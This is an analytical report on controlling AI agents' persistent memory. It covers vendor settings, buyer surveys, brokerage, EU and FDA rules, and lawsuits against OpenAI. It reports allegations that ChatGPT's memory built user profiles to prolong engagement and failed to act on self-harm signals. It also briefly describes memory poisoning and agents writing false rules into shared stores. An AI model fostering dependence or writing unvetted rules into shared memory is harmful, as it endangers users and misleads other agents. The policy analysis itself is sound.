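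Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, offered much less traceability. Microsoft said that Copilot's first memory feature, released in 2025, would remember "I prefer Python for all data science tasks" but would not infer a preference from a single request for Python code. A later version also learns from chat history. Microsoft began previewing it in November 2025 and scheduled the general release for September 2026 (Microsoft, 2025).

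In May 2026, Microsoft Copilot's memory was on by default, whereas GitHub keeps its Copilot Memory off for organisations until an administrator enables it. Administrators could turn Microsoft's version off, and could search, export and delete what it had stored. But they could not restrict what kind of information it saved, and the audit log did not record changes to memory. If a company deleted chats after three months, memories drawn from them could remain.

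Companies involved in a lawsuit often have to place a legal hold on documents, which prevents anyone from deleting possible evidence. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, warns that such holds do not preserve Copilot's memories. In August, Microsoft (2026) listed a remedy as in development, with release planned for September. It would keep past versions of memories for investigations while Copilot continued to manage the current ones.

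| | Claude Managed Agents | ChatGPT Enterprise | Microsoft 365 Copilot, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning memory off | The developer attaches no store | Administrators, by role | Administrators, for some or all users |
| Restricting writes | Read-only access, store by store | A switch for continually rewritten memory | None short of turning memory off |
| Inspecting and exporting | Website or API | Compliance interface | Legal search tools |
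| Keeping a history | A version for every change, for at least 30 days | Append-only activity logs for 30 days | None for memory |

Microsoft's plan would add a history before any limit on what Copilot may write. The timing suggests that Microsoft thought business customers would need the history once memory left preview, though the company did not give that reason.

### Evidence that buyers want control

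Okta's *Survey* (2026) comes closest to measuring what business buyers will pay for. Okta, which sells software that controls who can log in to what, commissioned interviews with 150 IT and security decision-makers in January 2026. Of these, 98% said controls on agents would affect their software renewals to some degree. Only 17% called the controls a significant requirement, while 59% expected a strong positive influence and 22% a moderate one. Most of these buyers would therefore count a lack of such controls against a vendor, but few would rule the vendor out.

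In the survey, Okta also asked buyers to rank the benefits of Cross App Access, a protocol it promotes for connecting agents to other software. Least privilege, the principle that an agent should have only the access it needs, ranked highest on average. Better audit trails were the second most frequently chosen benefit, and 49% of respondents considered audit trails critical before agents could go into production. Read-only memory is an application of least privilege, so these answers don't suggest that buyers want logs instead of restrictions. But Okta chose the benefits, listed them without prices, and asked about access to applications rather than memory.

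IDC (2026), a market research firm, reports gaps in both kinds of control. It calls the missing audit trail "the real gap" in managing agents, and it reports that 60% of security leaders lack basic controls to contain an agent and that 35% could not shut down one that had gone wrong. These numbers are clearer evidence that companies need such controls than that they would pay for them, since many of the same companies had presumably deployed agents anyway.

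EFR's *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026), written by security specialists for an association of large European banks and insurers, proposes treating an agent's memory as a regulated input to decisions. Companies would restrict who or what can write to it, log every write, and label each entry with its source. They would also separate what an agent has observed from the notes it may use to decide a case.

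In EFR's example, an agent that looks for fraud can write only information from trusted sources to the second kind of memory. If it infers a new rule from a tool's output, the rule is quarantined until it is validated. A rule such as "always order from supplier X" would also be quarantined. However, EFR was still seeking its members' views on these proposals before recommending them, so banks do not yet require them of vendors.

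Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has issued similar guidance for public bodies that use agents. It includes human review at key stages and human intervention before irreversible or high-risk actions. According to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*, it also covers the choice of technology, auditable records of decisions, and monitoring of memory. The guidance could influence what agencies buy, but a vendor could satisfy much of it by keeping good records and requiring approval for actions, though not for the notes an agent saves.

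Security specialists also worry about memory poisoning, the planting of false or malicious text in an agent's memory. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, named "Memory & Context Poisoning" one of the ten most critical risks in agent software, drawing on more than 100 contributors. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* includes the ten risks in a governance framework for the financial industry.

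In May 2026, six security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian edition, lists memory among the components that give attackers more ways in. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, summarised the recommendations, which include denying agents broad or unrestricted access and monitoring them continuously. The agencies also advised organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. A log with rollback makes a bad write reversible, and a read-only store contains it, so a company that follows this advice has reason to want both.

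### A wrong note in a store that 50 agents read

Suppose the office-fitting company now runs 50 purchasing agents that share one store of supplier rules. One agent reads the client's email from March and writes "use supplier X for lighting" in the store. All 50 can now see the note, and together they wrongly place ten orders a day with supplier X. An employee notices after three working days.

By then there are 30 wrong orders. If staff need 20 minutes to cancel and replace each one, the repairs take ten hours. Finding and correcting the note takes another hour. At $40 an hour, the mistake costs $440 in staff time, plus any cancellation fees. In general, the loss is

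L = nTh + i,

where n is the number of wrong orders per day, T is the number of days before somebody notices, h is the cost of repairing one order, and i is the cost of the investigation.

The audit log reduces i because it shows which session wrote the note, and staff can read that session's transcript to see how the agent misread the email. In Managed Agents, they can also see which sessions read the store, which helps them find the affected orders. Restoring the old text then takes a few minutes.

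But the log doesn't reduce n, and it reduces T only if somebody watches it. Detection can be slow even for incidents that security teams are looking for. In a survey for Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), commissioned by the agent security company Zenity, 58% of organisations said detection and response took five hours or longer. A wrong supplier preference doesn't trigger an alert, so it could easily last until someone reads the monthly accounts. After 15 working days, the loss in this example would be $2,040.

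Correcting the shared note may not undo all its effects either. Some agents may have copied the preference into their notes on individual clients, and the 30 orders remain in the purchasing history, where a later consolidation pass could treat them as evidence of a real preference. The correction itself can also fail. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview from a foundation for open-source agent software, describes a test of a shared memory service in which the duplicate check could reject a contradictory note before the system could replace the old one.

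If the shared store is read-only for all 50 agents, the write fails. The agent can still save the preference in its own notes on the client, where it affects one fiftieth of the orders. Over three days, this would cost about $8 in repairs and $40 for the investigation. The restriction would prevent about $390 of damage without making the agent more accurate. It would not help if a manager typed the same wrong rule into the store.

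Because the agents can't edit the shared rules, a person has to keep them up to date. Suppose the agents suggest ten changes a week, or about 500 a year. A manager might check each suggestion in three minutes if it links to the session it came from, or in ten if the manager has to search through emails for the source.

| Arrangement | What happens to the wrong note | Staff time for this mistake | Regular staff time |
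|---|---|---|---|
| Writable store with a log | All 50 agents use it until somebody notices | 11 hours | Little, unless someone monitors the log |
| Read-only store, suggestions without sources | It affects one agent, unless the manager approves it | About 1 hour | 83 hours a year |
| Read-only store, suggestions linked to the log | The same | About 1 hour | 25 hours a year |

The 25 hours cost $1,000 a year. If the manager catches half of the bad suggestions, review breaks even when about 5 of the 500 are bad. Without the links, review costs about $3,300, and about 17 would have to be bad for review to break even. If mistakes usually went unnoticed for 15 days, one or two bad suggestions a year would justify review with links. All these numbers are invented, but the loss from a bad note grows with the number of agents that read it, while the time needed to check the note stays the same.

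### Do logs replace restrictions or make them cheaper?

The argument that logs will replace restrictions is convincing for notes that only one agent or employee uses. Logging interrupts nobody, most notes are harmless, text is easy to restore, and a company that can trace any change may see little reason to pay a manager to approve each one. In the example, a mistake in such a note costs about $48, so review with links would pay for itself only if more than about 4% of suggestions were bad, even if the manager caught every bad one.

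Microsoft offered businesses a Copilot memory feature that was on by default, with no log of changes and no control over what Copilot saved. This suggests that many businesses will accept memory without those safeguards, though it doesn't prove that buyers were content, because the feature was in preview and administrators could switch it off. The release also shows that a large vendor could put memory into offices before building the audit trail that buyers ask for in surveys.

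The case for keeping restrictions is stronger for shared rules. A log cannot undo an order that an agent has already placed, and it helps only if someone notices the problem. But it can make approval much faster, because the reviewer can go straight to the source. If the log also lets staff trace and reverse mistakes in client notes, the company can leave those notes writable and save its reviewers' time for the rules that all 50 agents follow. AAIF similarly distinguishes instructions that people have approved from notes that an agent has inferred, and warns that the notes can gain too much authority when a system stores both together.

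Like ChatGPT's optional controls, the read-only setting doesn't drive customers away, so competition gives Anthropic little reason to remove it. A company that turns the setting on has a financial reason to keep it on, because it would otherwise pay for many of the mistakes the setting prevents, including the hours spent replacing wrong orders. That reason is weaker when outsiders bear the loss, as supplier Y does when its orders go to supplier X.

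Stores in Managed Agents are writable by default, so customers still have to choose to make them read-only. The surveys do not show how many do. If most shared stores were read-only, that would be better evidence of demand than anything buyers tell Okta. If few were, companies might have decided that logs were enough, or their developers might never have thought about the default.

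## Laws on records, logs and medical devices that limit rewriting

A company that runs purchasing agents can choose whether to make the agents' shared notes read-only, but US federal rules have limited the rewriting of stockbrokers' trading records since 1997. The European Union will require some AI systems to log events, and US medical device law restricts changes to software already on the market. The device rules come closest to restricting what an agent writes in its own notes. The brokerage and EU rules mostly protect official records or require logs, so an agent can comply with both while freely rewriting its memory.

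### Brokers' records, from unalterable to traceable

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers the records of broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. In 1997 the SEC let these firms keep the records electronically, provided that nobody could rewrite or erase them. This format is called "write once, read many", or WORM. At first it usually meant optical disks, but the SEC later accepted software that blocked changes. Carlton Fields' *FINRA Fines Firms for WORM Problems* explains that the SEC was worried about brokers who altered or destroyed order tickets and similar records to hide fraud.

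WORM remained the only lawful electronic format for about 26 years. Since January 2023, an amendment (SEC, 2022) has let firms instead use a system in which staff can change or delete a record, as long as the firm can recreate the original. The system must keep a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, including who made it, if a person did. The trail also covers automated actions, so it would have to include an AI agent's edits to a required record.

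This requirement is stricter than an ordinary audit log because the firm must preserve the original for as long as it must keep the record, which is three years for many records and longer for some. The voluntary version history in Anthropic's memory stores is guaranteed for only 30 days, and developers can erase the text of old versions. A broker that kept required records in such a store would need to copy every version elsewhere.

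### Industry's arguments and the SEC's answer

In 2017, five trade associations petitioned the SEC to drop the WORM requirement. They argued that firms kept WORM archives, which were expensive snapshots, only to satisfy the rule, and did their daily work in live systems that changed with every trade. They said even government examiners usually asked for records from the live systems, which were easier to search. The SEC accepted most of this, but noted that its staff would ask for the WORM copy if they suspected someone had altered a record. The rule existed to catch such alterations, so an archive could have been useful even if examiners rarely opened it.

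The SEC used the petitioners' estimate that a large firm would pay $10 million to build a WORM system and $1.2 million a year to run it. It estimated that an audit-trail system would cost $1 million to build and $120,000 a year to run. Over ten years, the WORM system would cost $22 million and the audit-trail system $2.2 million. The petitioners had an interest in a high figure for WORM, but even half that saving would explain why they wanted the change.

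The petition also proposed a looser standard, already used by the regulator of futures markets, under which firms need only "appropriate systems and controls" to keep records authentic and reliable. The SEC refused because examiners could not test that standard against a specific result. With an audit trail, examiners can ask a firm for the original of an altered record and see whether the firm can produce it. A rule on agent memory could similarly require a company to show what a note said on the day the agent relied on it.

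### Whether the fines were large enough

A rule changes a firm's incentives only if breaking it is likely to cost more than it saves. In late 2016, FINRA, the self-regulatory body that oversees American brokers, fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for failing to keep records in WORM (write once, read many) format, in most cases for prolonged periods. According to the law firm Hunton, the fines ranged from $500,000 to $4 million, and each firm's failures affected millions of records or more.

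The average fine was $1.2 million, the same as the petitioners' estimate for running a WORM system for one year. By their figures, a large firm that went without such a system for ten years would have saved almost $21 million, even after paying the average fine. The 12 firms probably saved much less, since they may have had WORM systems that covered only some of their records. But the comparison shows how a ban can stay in force for two decades while large firms break it. In the earlier two-firm model, a rule raises k, the cost of dropping a safeguard, by the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught.

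The cheaper audit trail reduces what a firm saves by breaking the rule. A firm that avoids $2.2 million in costs over ten years and then pays a $1.2 million fine saves only $1 million, before legal fees and damage to its reputation. More firms may therefore obey the looser rule than obeyed the strict one.

### Whether an agent's notes count as records

Both formats apply only to records that the SEC's rules require a firm to keep. In 2022 the SEC explained that the audit trail needs to cover only the final record. It gave the example of a blotter, a broker's daily list of trades and payments. Software may update the underlying data all day, but the firm needs a trail only for the daily record. To make this clear, the SEC deleted a phrase from its proposal that would have covered "interim iterations".

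An agent's working notes look more like those interim updates than like the blotter. Suppose a broker's agent notes that a client wants to own fewer airline shares. A consolidation pass later changes this to "avoids travel stocks", and the agent writes to the client recommending that they sell their shares in a hotel company. The broker would probably have to keep that message, but might not have to keep either version of the note, even though the faulty rewrite caused the bad advice. The broker would have to keep the note if it were itself a required record, for example if the agent wrote down a client's order to sell and the firm had no other order ticket.

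*AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026), a discussion among lawyers and a compliance specialist, gives the same uncertain answer. AI output used as evidence of a compliance process may be a record, while a draft that somebody edits and saves elsewhere may not be. Messages between a customer and a firm's chatbot are the clearest case for keeping everything. For agents that work only inside the firm, Diana thinks most financial institutions accept the risk of keeping too little, because their lawyers do not want to stand in the way of AI. Some firms compromise by keeping Microsoft Copilot material for longer than usual, but not in an unalterable archive.

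If the race-to-the-bottom argument is right, firms would behave this way where the law is unclear. A compliance department that insisted on preserving every version of every note could slow its firm down while rivals went ahead. But Diana does not mention rivals, and enthusiasm for AI within each firm could produce the same result.

Regulators have not yet settled whether firms must limit how agents rewrite their memory. FINRA's *Agentic AI Graphic* (2026) creates no new duties and reminds firms that existing rules apply whatever technology they use. FINRA's chief information officer, Steve Randich, has made the same point about AI, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. FINRA's latest annual report suggests that firms consider keeping logs of prompts and outputs, recording which model version they used, and tracking what agents do, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory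 Oversight Report* (2025). A firm could follow all of these suggestions and still let its agents overwrite their notes. FINRA's *GenAI* also warns that agents may unintentionally store sensitive information, which is a reason to limit what they can save.

The record-keeping rules may soon become narrower. Broker-dealers must keep communications about their "business as such", a phrase that has had no definition since 1961. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC planned to propose clarifying or removing it. Pressure for change followed penalties against firms whose staff had discussed business on channels that the firms did not archive. Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* puts the total penalties at over $1.1 billion, while the trade association SIFMA counts more than $2.2 billion, according to FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls on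 SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules*. By either count, regulators penalized firms far more heavily for missing messages than they had for alterable records in 2016.

SIFMA responded with its *Proposal for Modernizing Communications Retention Rules* (2025), which would reduce the range of electronic communications that firms must keep and cut the retention period for investment advisers from five years to three. *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers* (Corso, 2026) reported on November 30, 2026 that the SEC had told the White House it could soon propose lighter record-keeping for advisers. If the SEC also narrows the rule for brokers, an agent's internal notes will be even less likely to count as records.

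### Logs under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates the AI system instead of the firm's records. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for purposes listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime.

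According to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, the logs should help people identify situations in which the system becomes risky or undergoes a "substantial modification", monitor it after sale, and check how it operates in use. Articles 19 and 26 cover how long companies keep the logs. Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping*, a manufacturer's draft compliance notes, states that the provider of a system keeps the logs it controls, and the organisation that uses the system keeps logs for at least six months.

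None of this forbids an agent from changing its memory. A recruitment agent might see three graduates of one college leave their jobs early and write "graduates of this college do not stay". Under Article 12, the agent could save the note and use it to rank the next thousand applicants, though the log might make it possible to find this out afterwards. If the log includes changes to memory, an investigator can see when the note appeared and which applicants it may have affected. A log of only applications and scores would show that graduates of the college scored badly, but not why.

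Article 12 doesn't mention memory, but a provider would struggle to defend a log that omits it, because a stored note can make a system risky. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging each use of a model and giving every version of a dataset a unique identifier. An engineer could treat the memory store as a dataset and record its version beside each score.

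*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from confused responsibilities or weak oversight. With human-curated memory, for example, the log might show that a recruiter approved the note about the college, but not whether the recruiter knew it was based on three people. The six-month minimum for keeping logs leaves another gap, because the note could still be in use after a year, when the organisation may already have deleted the log of how it arose.

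Article 15 of the Act comes closer to restricting rewriting. It requires high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later operations. The recruitment agent would create such a feedback loop if it rejected the college's graduates and later treated those rejections as evidence against them. Read-only memory would be one way to prevent this, but a provider could choose another, and lawyers could dispute whether an agent that only saves notes "continues to learn".

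These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them by 16 months for Annex III uses, such as recruitment, and by 12 months for Annex I products. They now take effect on December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 respectively, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Until then, Article 12 does not require companies to log their agents' memory. The delay could leave a lasting gap in the records, because an agent that starts work in 2026 may have well over a year of notes by the time logging becomes compulsory, and a log that begins in December 2027 cannot show where the older notes came from.

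### Medical devices that change after authorisation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires manufacturers to get a new authorisation for each significant change to a medical device before the change reaches patients. This works badly for software that modifies itself, a problem that National Law Review's *FDA Releases Long-Anticipated Guidance* calls the FDA's primary challenge in regulating AI devices.

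The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer includes in its original application so that it can make the changes the plan covers without applying again (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024). The FDA published its final guidance in December 2024 and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The plan's three parts describe the planned changes, give the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and assess their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The final guidance added a section on version control, according to RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory specialists.

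Whether self-edited memory could fit such a plan depends first on whether a new note changes the device at all. Take an invented device that recommends doses of a blood thinner. Its advice is

a = f(θ, m, x),

where θ is the model's parameters, m is its memory, and x is the data on the current patient. A new kidney test changes x, and the device is built to handle that. But suppose the agent saves the lesson "give patients over 75 a lower dose". The lesson changes m, so a patient with exactly the same data would get different advice tomorrow. Retraining the model would change θ and could have the same effect on the patient. It would make little sense to control the retraining and ignore the note.

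Notes about a single patient are harder to classify. "Bled after the March dose" is data if a nurse recorded it, while "Tolerates high doses well" is a conclusion. An agent might draw that conclusion from two visits, and it could change the advice more than any test result.

A manufacturer could hardly get approval for a plan that allows unrestricted self-editing. Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* describes a plan as stating what modifications the manufacturer will make from the software's continued learning, and how. A plan to let the agent save whatever lessons it finds useful would not identify any modification that the FDA could assess. A narrower plan might work, such as one that lets the agent propose dose reductions of up to 10% for listed groups of patients and requires each proposal to be tested before the device uses it. The agent would draft changes within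 fixed limits, and a system-enforced check would determine which ones took effect.

The testing would also limit how often the memory could change. Suppose the manufacturer wants to be 95% confident that a new note causes dangerous advice in fewer than one case in 1,000. If it tests n independent cases and finds no failures, it needs

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives n of about 3,000. At 5 cents a case, slightly more than the strongest agent cost per question in Peng's memory test, one round of testing costs $150. An agent that saved 20 lessons a day would run up $3,000 a day in tests. If the manufacturer collected the lessons and tested them together once a month, it would pay $150 a month. Realistic cases with answers agreed by doctors would cost far more to prepare, and the manufacturer would need fresh ones regularly, because lessons can become fitted to a test that never changes.

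The cheapest way to comply would therefore be to keep the memory read-only between tested releases. This would also simplify version control. If 200 hospitals each had a copy that edited its own notes, the manufacturer would soon have to track 200 different versions of the device instead of one updated monthly.

The guidance only makes recommendations, but they carry weight because vendors need authorisation for software that the law treats as a medical device. Other software doesn't need it, so an assistant that schedules a hospital's appointments could go on rewriting its notes. A vendor that wants to avoid the FDA therefore has a reason to sell its agent as an office tool.

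### What a binding rule does to competition

When regulators enforce a rule on every competitor, no firm can lawfully win customers by dropping the safeguard. In the two-firm game, each firm dropped its restriction because it would otherwise have lost business to a rival that dropped its own. A maker of dosing software that must test every lesson does not face that problem if its rivals must test theirs too.

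Firms can still try to change the rule together, as the brokers' associations did. They had to make their case in public, and the SEC rejected part of it and took five years from their petition to amend the rule. A vendor can change a default setting much faster. The brokers' success also does not show that competition weakened the safeguard, since every firm bore the cost of WORM and technology had changed greatly since 1997.

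An audit trail was a reasonable substitute for write-once (WORM) storage because the SEC wanted to stop brokers from hiding fraud, and a broker can't hide fraud by altering an order ticket if examiners can recover the original. An audit trail would protect much less against harm from agent memory, because recovering the original note would not undo a dose already given or a job applicant's rejection. To prevent such harm, a law has to control a note before the agent uses it, as the FDA's rules could for medical devices.

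## Liability for harm linked to an assistant's memory

Liability law applies after someone is harmed, whereas the FDA reviews a medical device before it reaches patients. Still, a company that expects to pay for harm linked to its assistant's memory has an incentive to restrict that memory in advance. So far that incentive looks weak in the United States. Families and state governments have sued OpenAI over deaths and other harm linked to ChatGPT. Some of the lawsuits partly blame its memory, but the plaintiffs mostly ask for refusals, warnings and age checks. The European Union's new liability rules, which cover products sold from December 9, 2026, apply more directly to software that changes after sale.

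### The Raine family's suit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT about his distress. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The claims below are their allegations, not a court's findings.

Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that OpenAI designed several features of its model GPT-4o, including memory, flattery and human-like expressions of empathy, to make users emotionally dependent on it. Memory was on by default, and their son Adam left it on. The Raines allege that ChatGPT saved details of his values, beliefs and tastes, built a "comprehensive psychiatric profile" of him, and used it to keep him talking.

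The Raines also allege that ChatGPT failed to act on what it had stored. Its memory recorded that Adam was 16 and had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". OpenAI's separate moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. They argue that a reasonable system would have treated this evidence as a sign of an emergency, but that OpenAI had programmed ChatGPT to assume innocent intent in each new interaction.

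The first allegation is that ChatGPT remembered too much, and the second is that it made too little use of what it remembered. Neither allegation involves a false note or a harmful rewrite. For almost all of the time Adam used ChatGPT, its only memory feature was the original list of saved memories. Requiring his approval for each note would probably have changed little, because the notes recorded things he had told ChatGPT himself.

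The Raines also allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch to May 13, 2024, a day before Google was due to present a new model, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. If they prove this, it will be evidence that competition eroded testing, but weaker evidence about memory, which OpenAI had announced three months before the launch.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Claims Journal (2025), OpenAI argues that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also blames misuse, because its terms forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds the claim that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively. The statement does not discuss memory.

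In February 2026 a California court ordered twelve cases against OpenAI to be coordinated, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Coordination puts the cases before one judge without deciding who is right. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence's point of view early that year, notes that the court handling Raine had not yet resolved whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused the harm. In October the plaintiffs' lawyers were still adding cases.

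### The states' suits

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that memory lets ChatGPT reinforce whatever a user has told it and simulate a personal connection, which draws the user into longer conversations. It also alleges that ChatGPT stores personal information from account holders of any age, including children under 13, without properly notifying parents or getting their consent.

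Florida claims that OpenAI could have used "reasonable alternative designs", including a chatbot without the harmful features the complaint describes. Memory is arguably one of those features, but the state does not propose a particular limit on it. In September the state asked the court for a temporary injunction. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* lists requested orders that would bar minors from ChatGPT, require warnings at each login and stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations, but none that would restrict memory for adult users. OpenAI responded that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy, lists the case as under deliberation.

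Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. The main charge is misleading claims of safety, and a second is the collection of children's data, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Some of the states want OpenAI to delete data it allegedly took from minors unlawfully, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. Such an order could cover saved memories, but OpenAI could comply without changing how it writes new memories for adults. The company says it has introduced age-specific protections and will keep improving them.

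### How US courts judge a design

Product liability law differs between states, but courts mostly use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect in normal or foreseeable use. Under the risk-benefit test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The Raines and Florida invoke both tests.

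A safer alternative design matters most in the second test. Let H be the expected harm that the alternative would prevent, C its extra cost, and B the usefulness it would sacrifice. The alternative supports the plaintiff's case if

H > C + B.

Many states require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. California is more favourable to plaintiffs. Once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The jury can consider the feasibility of a safer design, among other factors.

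The *First Amended Complaint* proposes a hard refusal as the safer alternative. The Raines point out that OpenAI once required ChatGPT to refuse discussions of self-harm and still made it refuse requests for copyrighted text. OpenAI could adopt their alternative in full without changing its memory system.

Plaintiffs must also show that product liability law covers chatbots. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a suit against another chatbot company, a federal court let design claims proceed in May 2025, but the parties settled before it reached the merits. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), courts increasingly ask whether a particular feature works like a product component or safety mechanism, instead of whether software in general is a product. That approach would let a plaintiff challenge a chatbot's memory feature by itself.

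Technology companies often rely on Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. Plaintiffs argue that persistent memory falls outside this protection because the company designed the feature. A related argument succeeded in California, where a judge in June 2026 upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm that the jury attributed to design features, as Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains. Meta expects to win on appeal.

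### A rival's memory as the safer design

A restricted memory would be a stronger alternative where rewriting caused the injury. Suppose a user tells an assistant that penicillin once made their throat swell. A consolidation pass shortens this to "had a throat problem after taking medicine", and a later one drops it as old and unimportant. The next year, the user asks whether any of their allergies rule out a leftover antibiotic. The assistant finds none, and the user takes the antibiotic and ends up in hospital.

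Here the plaintiff could point to a rival product that keeps the user's original words beside each note and checks them before giving advice. A product already on sale is good evidence that its design is feasible. GitHub's Copilot checks its notes against their sources, though for code. ChatGPT still offers its old list of saved memories, so OpenAI would find it hard to argue that memory is impossible without constant rewriting.

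Zhang and colleagues' experiments would also help the plaintiff, because agents that kept raw examples did better than agents that rewrote their notes. If keeping the original words adds little expense and improves the answers, C is small and B may even be negative. If restrictions had a large alignment tax, the company could defend self-edited memory by arguing that restrictions would make the assistant less useful. Evidence that a restriction has a small alignment tax therefore weakens the competitive reason to drop it and strengthens a lawsuit against a company that does.

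The company would reply that fixed notes can also injure people. A list that still shows an old dose after a doctor has changed it is dangerous, and in OpenAI's own tests, its newest memory stayed current better than the previous one. H must therefore be the harm the alternative prevents minus any harm it adds. The plaintiff must also show that the alternative would have prevented this injury, and a read-only store would not protect a user whose allergy nobody entered.

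### The EU's Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853 replaces European rules from 1985 that lawmakers wrote with physical goods in mind. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. In a state that misses the deadline, an injured person cannot enforce the directive directly against a company and must rely on the existing national rules.

The directive counts software, including AI systems used over the internet, as a product. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and this exemption may cover OpenClaw itself. A company that builds OpenClaw into a product it sells would still be liable for defects in that product.

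A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judging this must consider how any ability to keep learning or gain new features after sale affects the product. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Lawyers may dispute whether saving notes counts as learning, as they may under the AI Act. But courts must consider all the circumstances, so they could take a rewritten allergy note into account either way.

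The rules on timing also favour the injured person. A manufacturer can normally escape liability if a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It cannot use that defence for defects caused by software or updates it still controls, and a vendor that runs an assistant on its own servers keeps a lot of control. According to the preamble, continuous learning can also change an AI system so substantially that the law treats it as newly placed on the market. A self-edited memory could therefore bring an older product under the new rules, although a few notes about one user's holidays surely would not be a substantial enough change.

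Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one is or becomes available, so a rival's restricted memory carries less weight than it does in the American risk-benefit test. A claimant could still use the rival's design as evidence of how much safety people can reasonably expect.

The rules on evidence may affect memory design more than the definition of a defect does. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can rebut each presumption.

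A vendor with a full version history could show that the allergy note was accurate when the assistant used it, or that the user had deleted it, while a vendor that overwrote the note and kept no earlier version would have little evidence to rebut a presumption. The rules therefore give vendors a reason to keep audit logs. They give vendors a reason to restrict writes only if the restrictions prevent enough injuries, because even an excellent log of a harmful rewrite is evidence against the vendor.

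The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses or damage to property used only for business. The office-fitting company could not use it to recover money spent on unwanted lamps, and supplier Y could not use it to recover the value of its lost orders.

### Whether damages are large enough

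In the earlier model, k is the cost to a firm of dropping a restriction. Liability adds to k only to the extent that the restriction would have prevented it. If OpenAI would face the same suit whether or not a person approved the assistant's notes, the suit adds nothing to k, however large the award.

Suppose a restriction would prevent n suits a year. Let q be the chance that a plaintiff wins, D the average award, and F the cost of defending each suit. The restriction then pays for itself if

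n(qD + F) > s,

where s is the business that the firm would lose by keeping it. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If self-edited memory brings in just 10 cents a year from each, s is $90 million. With awards of $10 million, a 30% chance of losing and $2 million in defence costs, the restriction would have to prevent 18 suits a year. Without the defence costs it would have to prevent 30, so the expense of litigation matters even to a company that usually wins. Chambers notes that companies may face extensive demands for documents about design decisions and testing long before trial.

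State penalties can grow much faster because they apply to each violation. Florida seeks up to $10,000 for each wilful violation and alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, including tens of thousands of children under 13. The table compares hypothetical outcomes with OpenAI's valuation, which The Next Web (2026) reported as $852 billion.

| Outcome | Total | Share of valuation |
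|---|---|---|
| One award of $10 million | $10 million | 0.001% |
| Sixteen such awards | $160 million | 0.02% |
| $10,000 for each of 50,000 children | $500 million | 0.06% |
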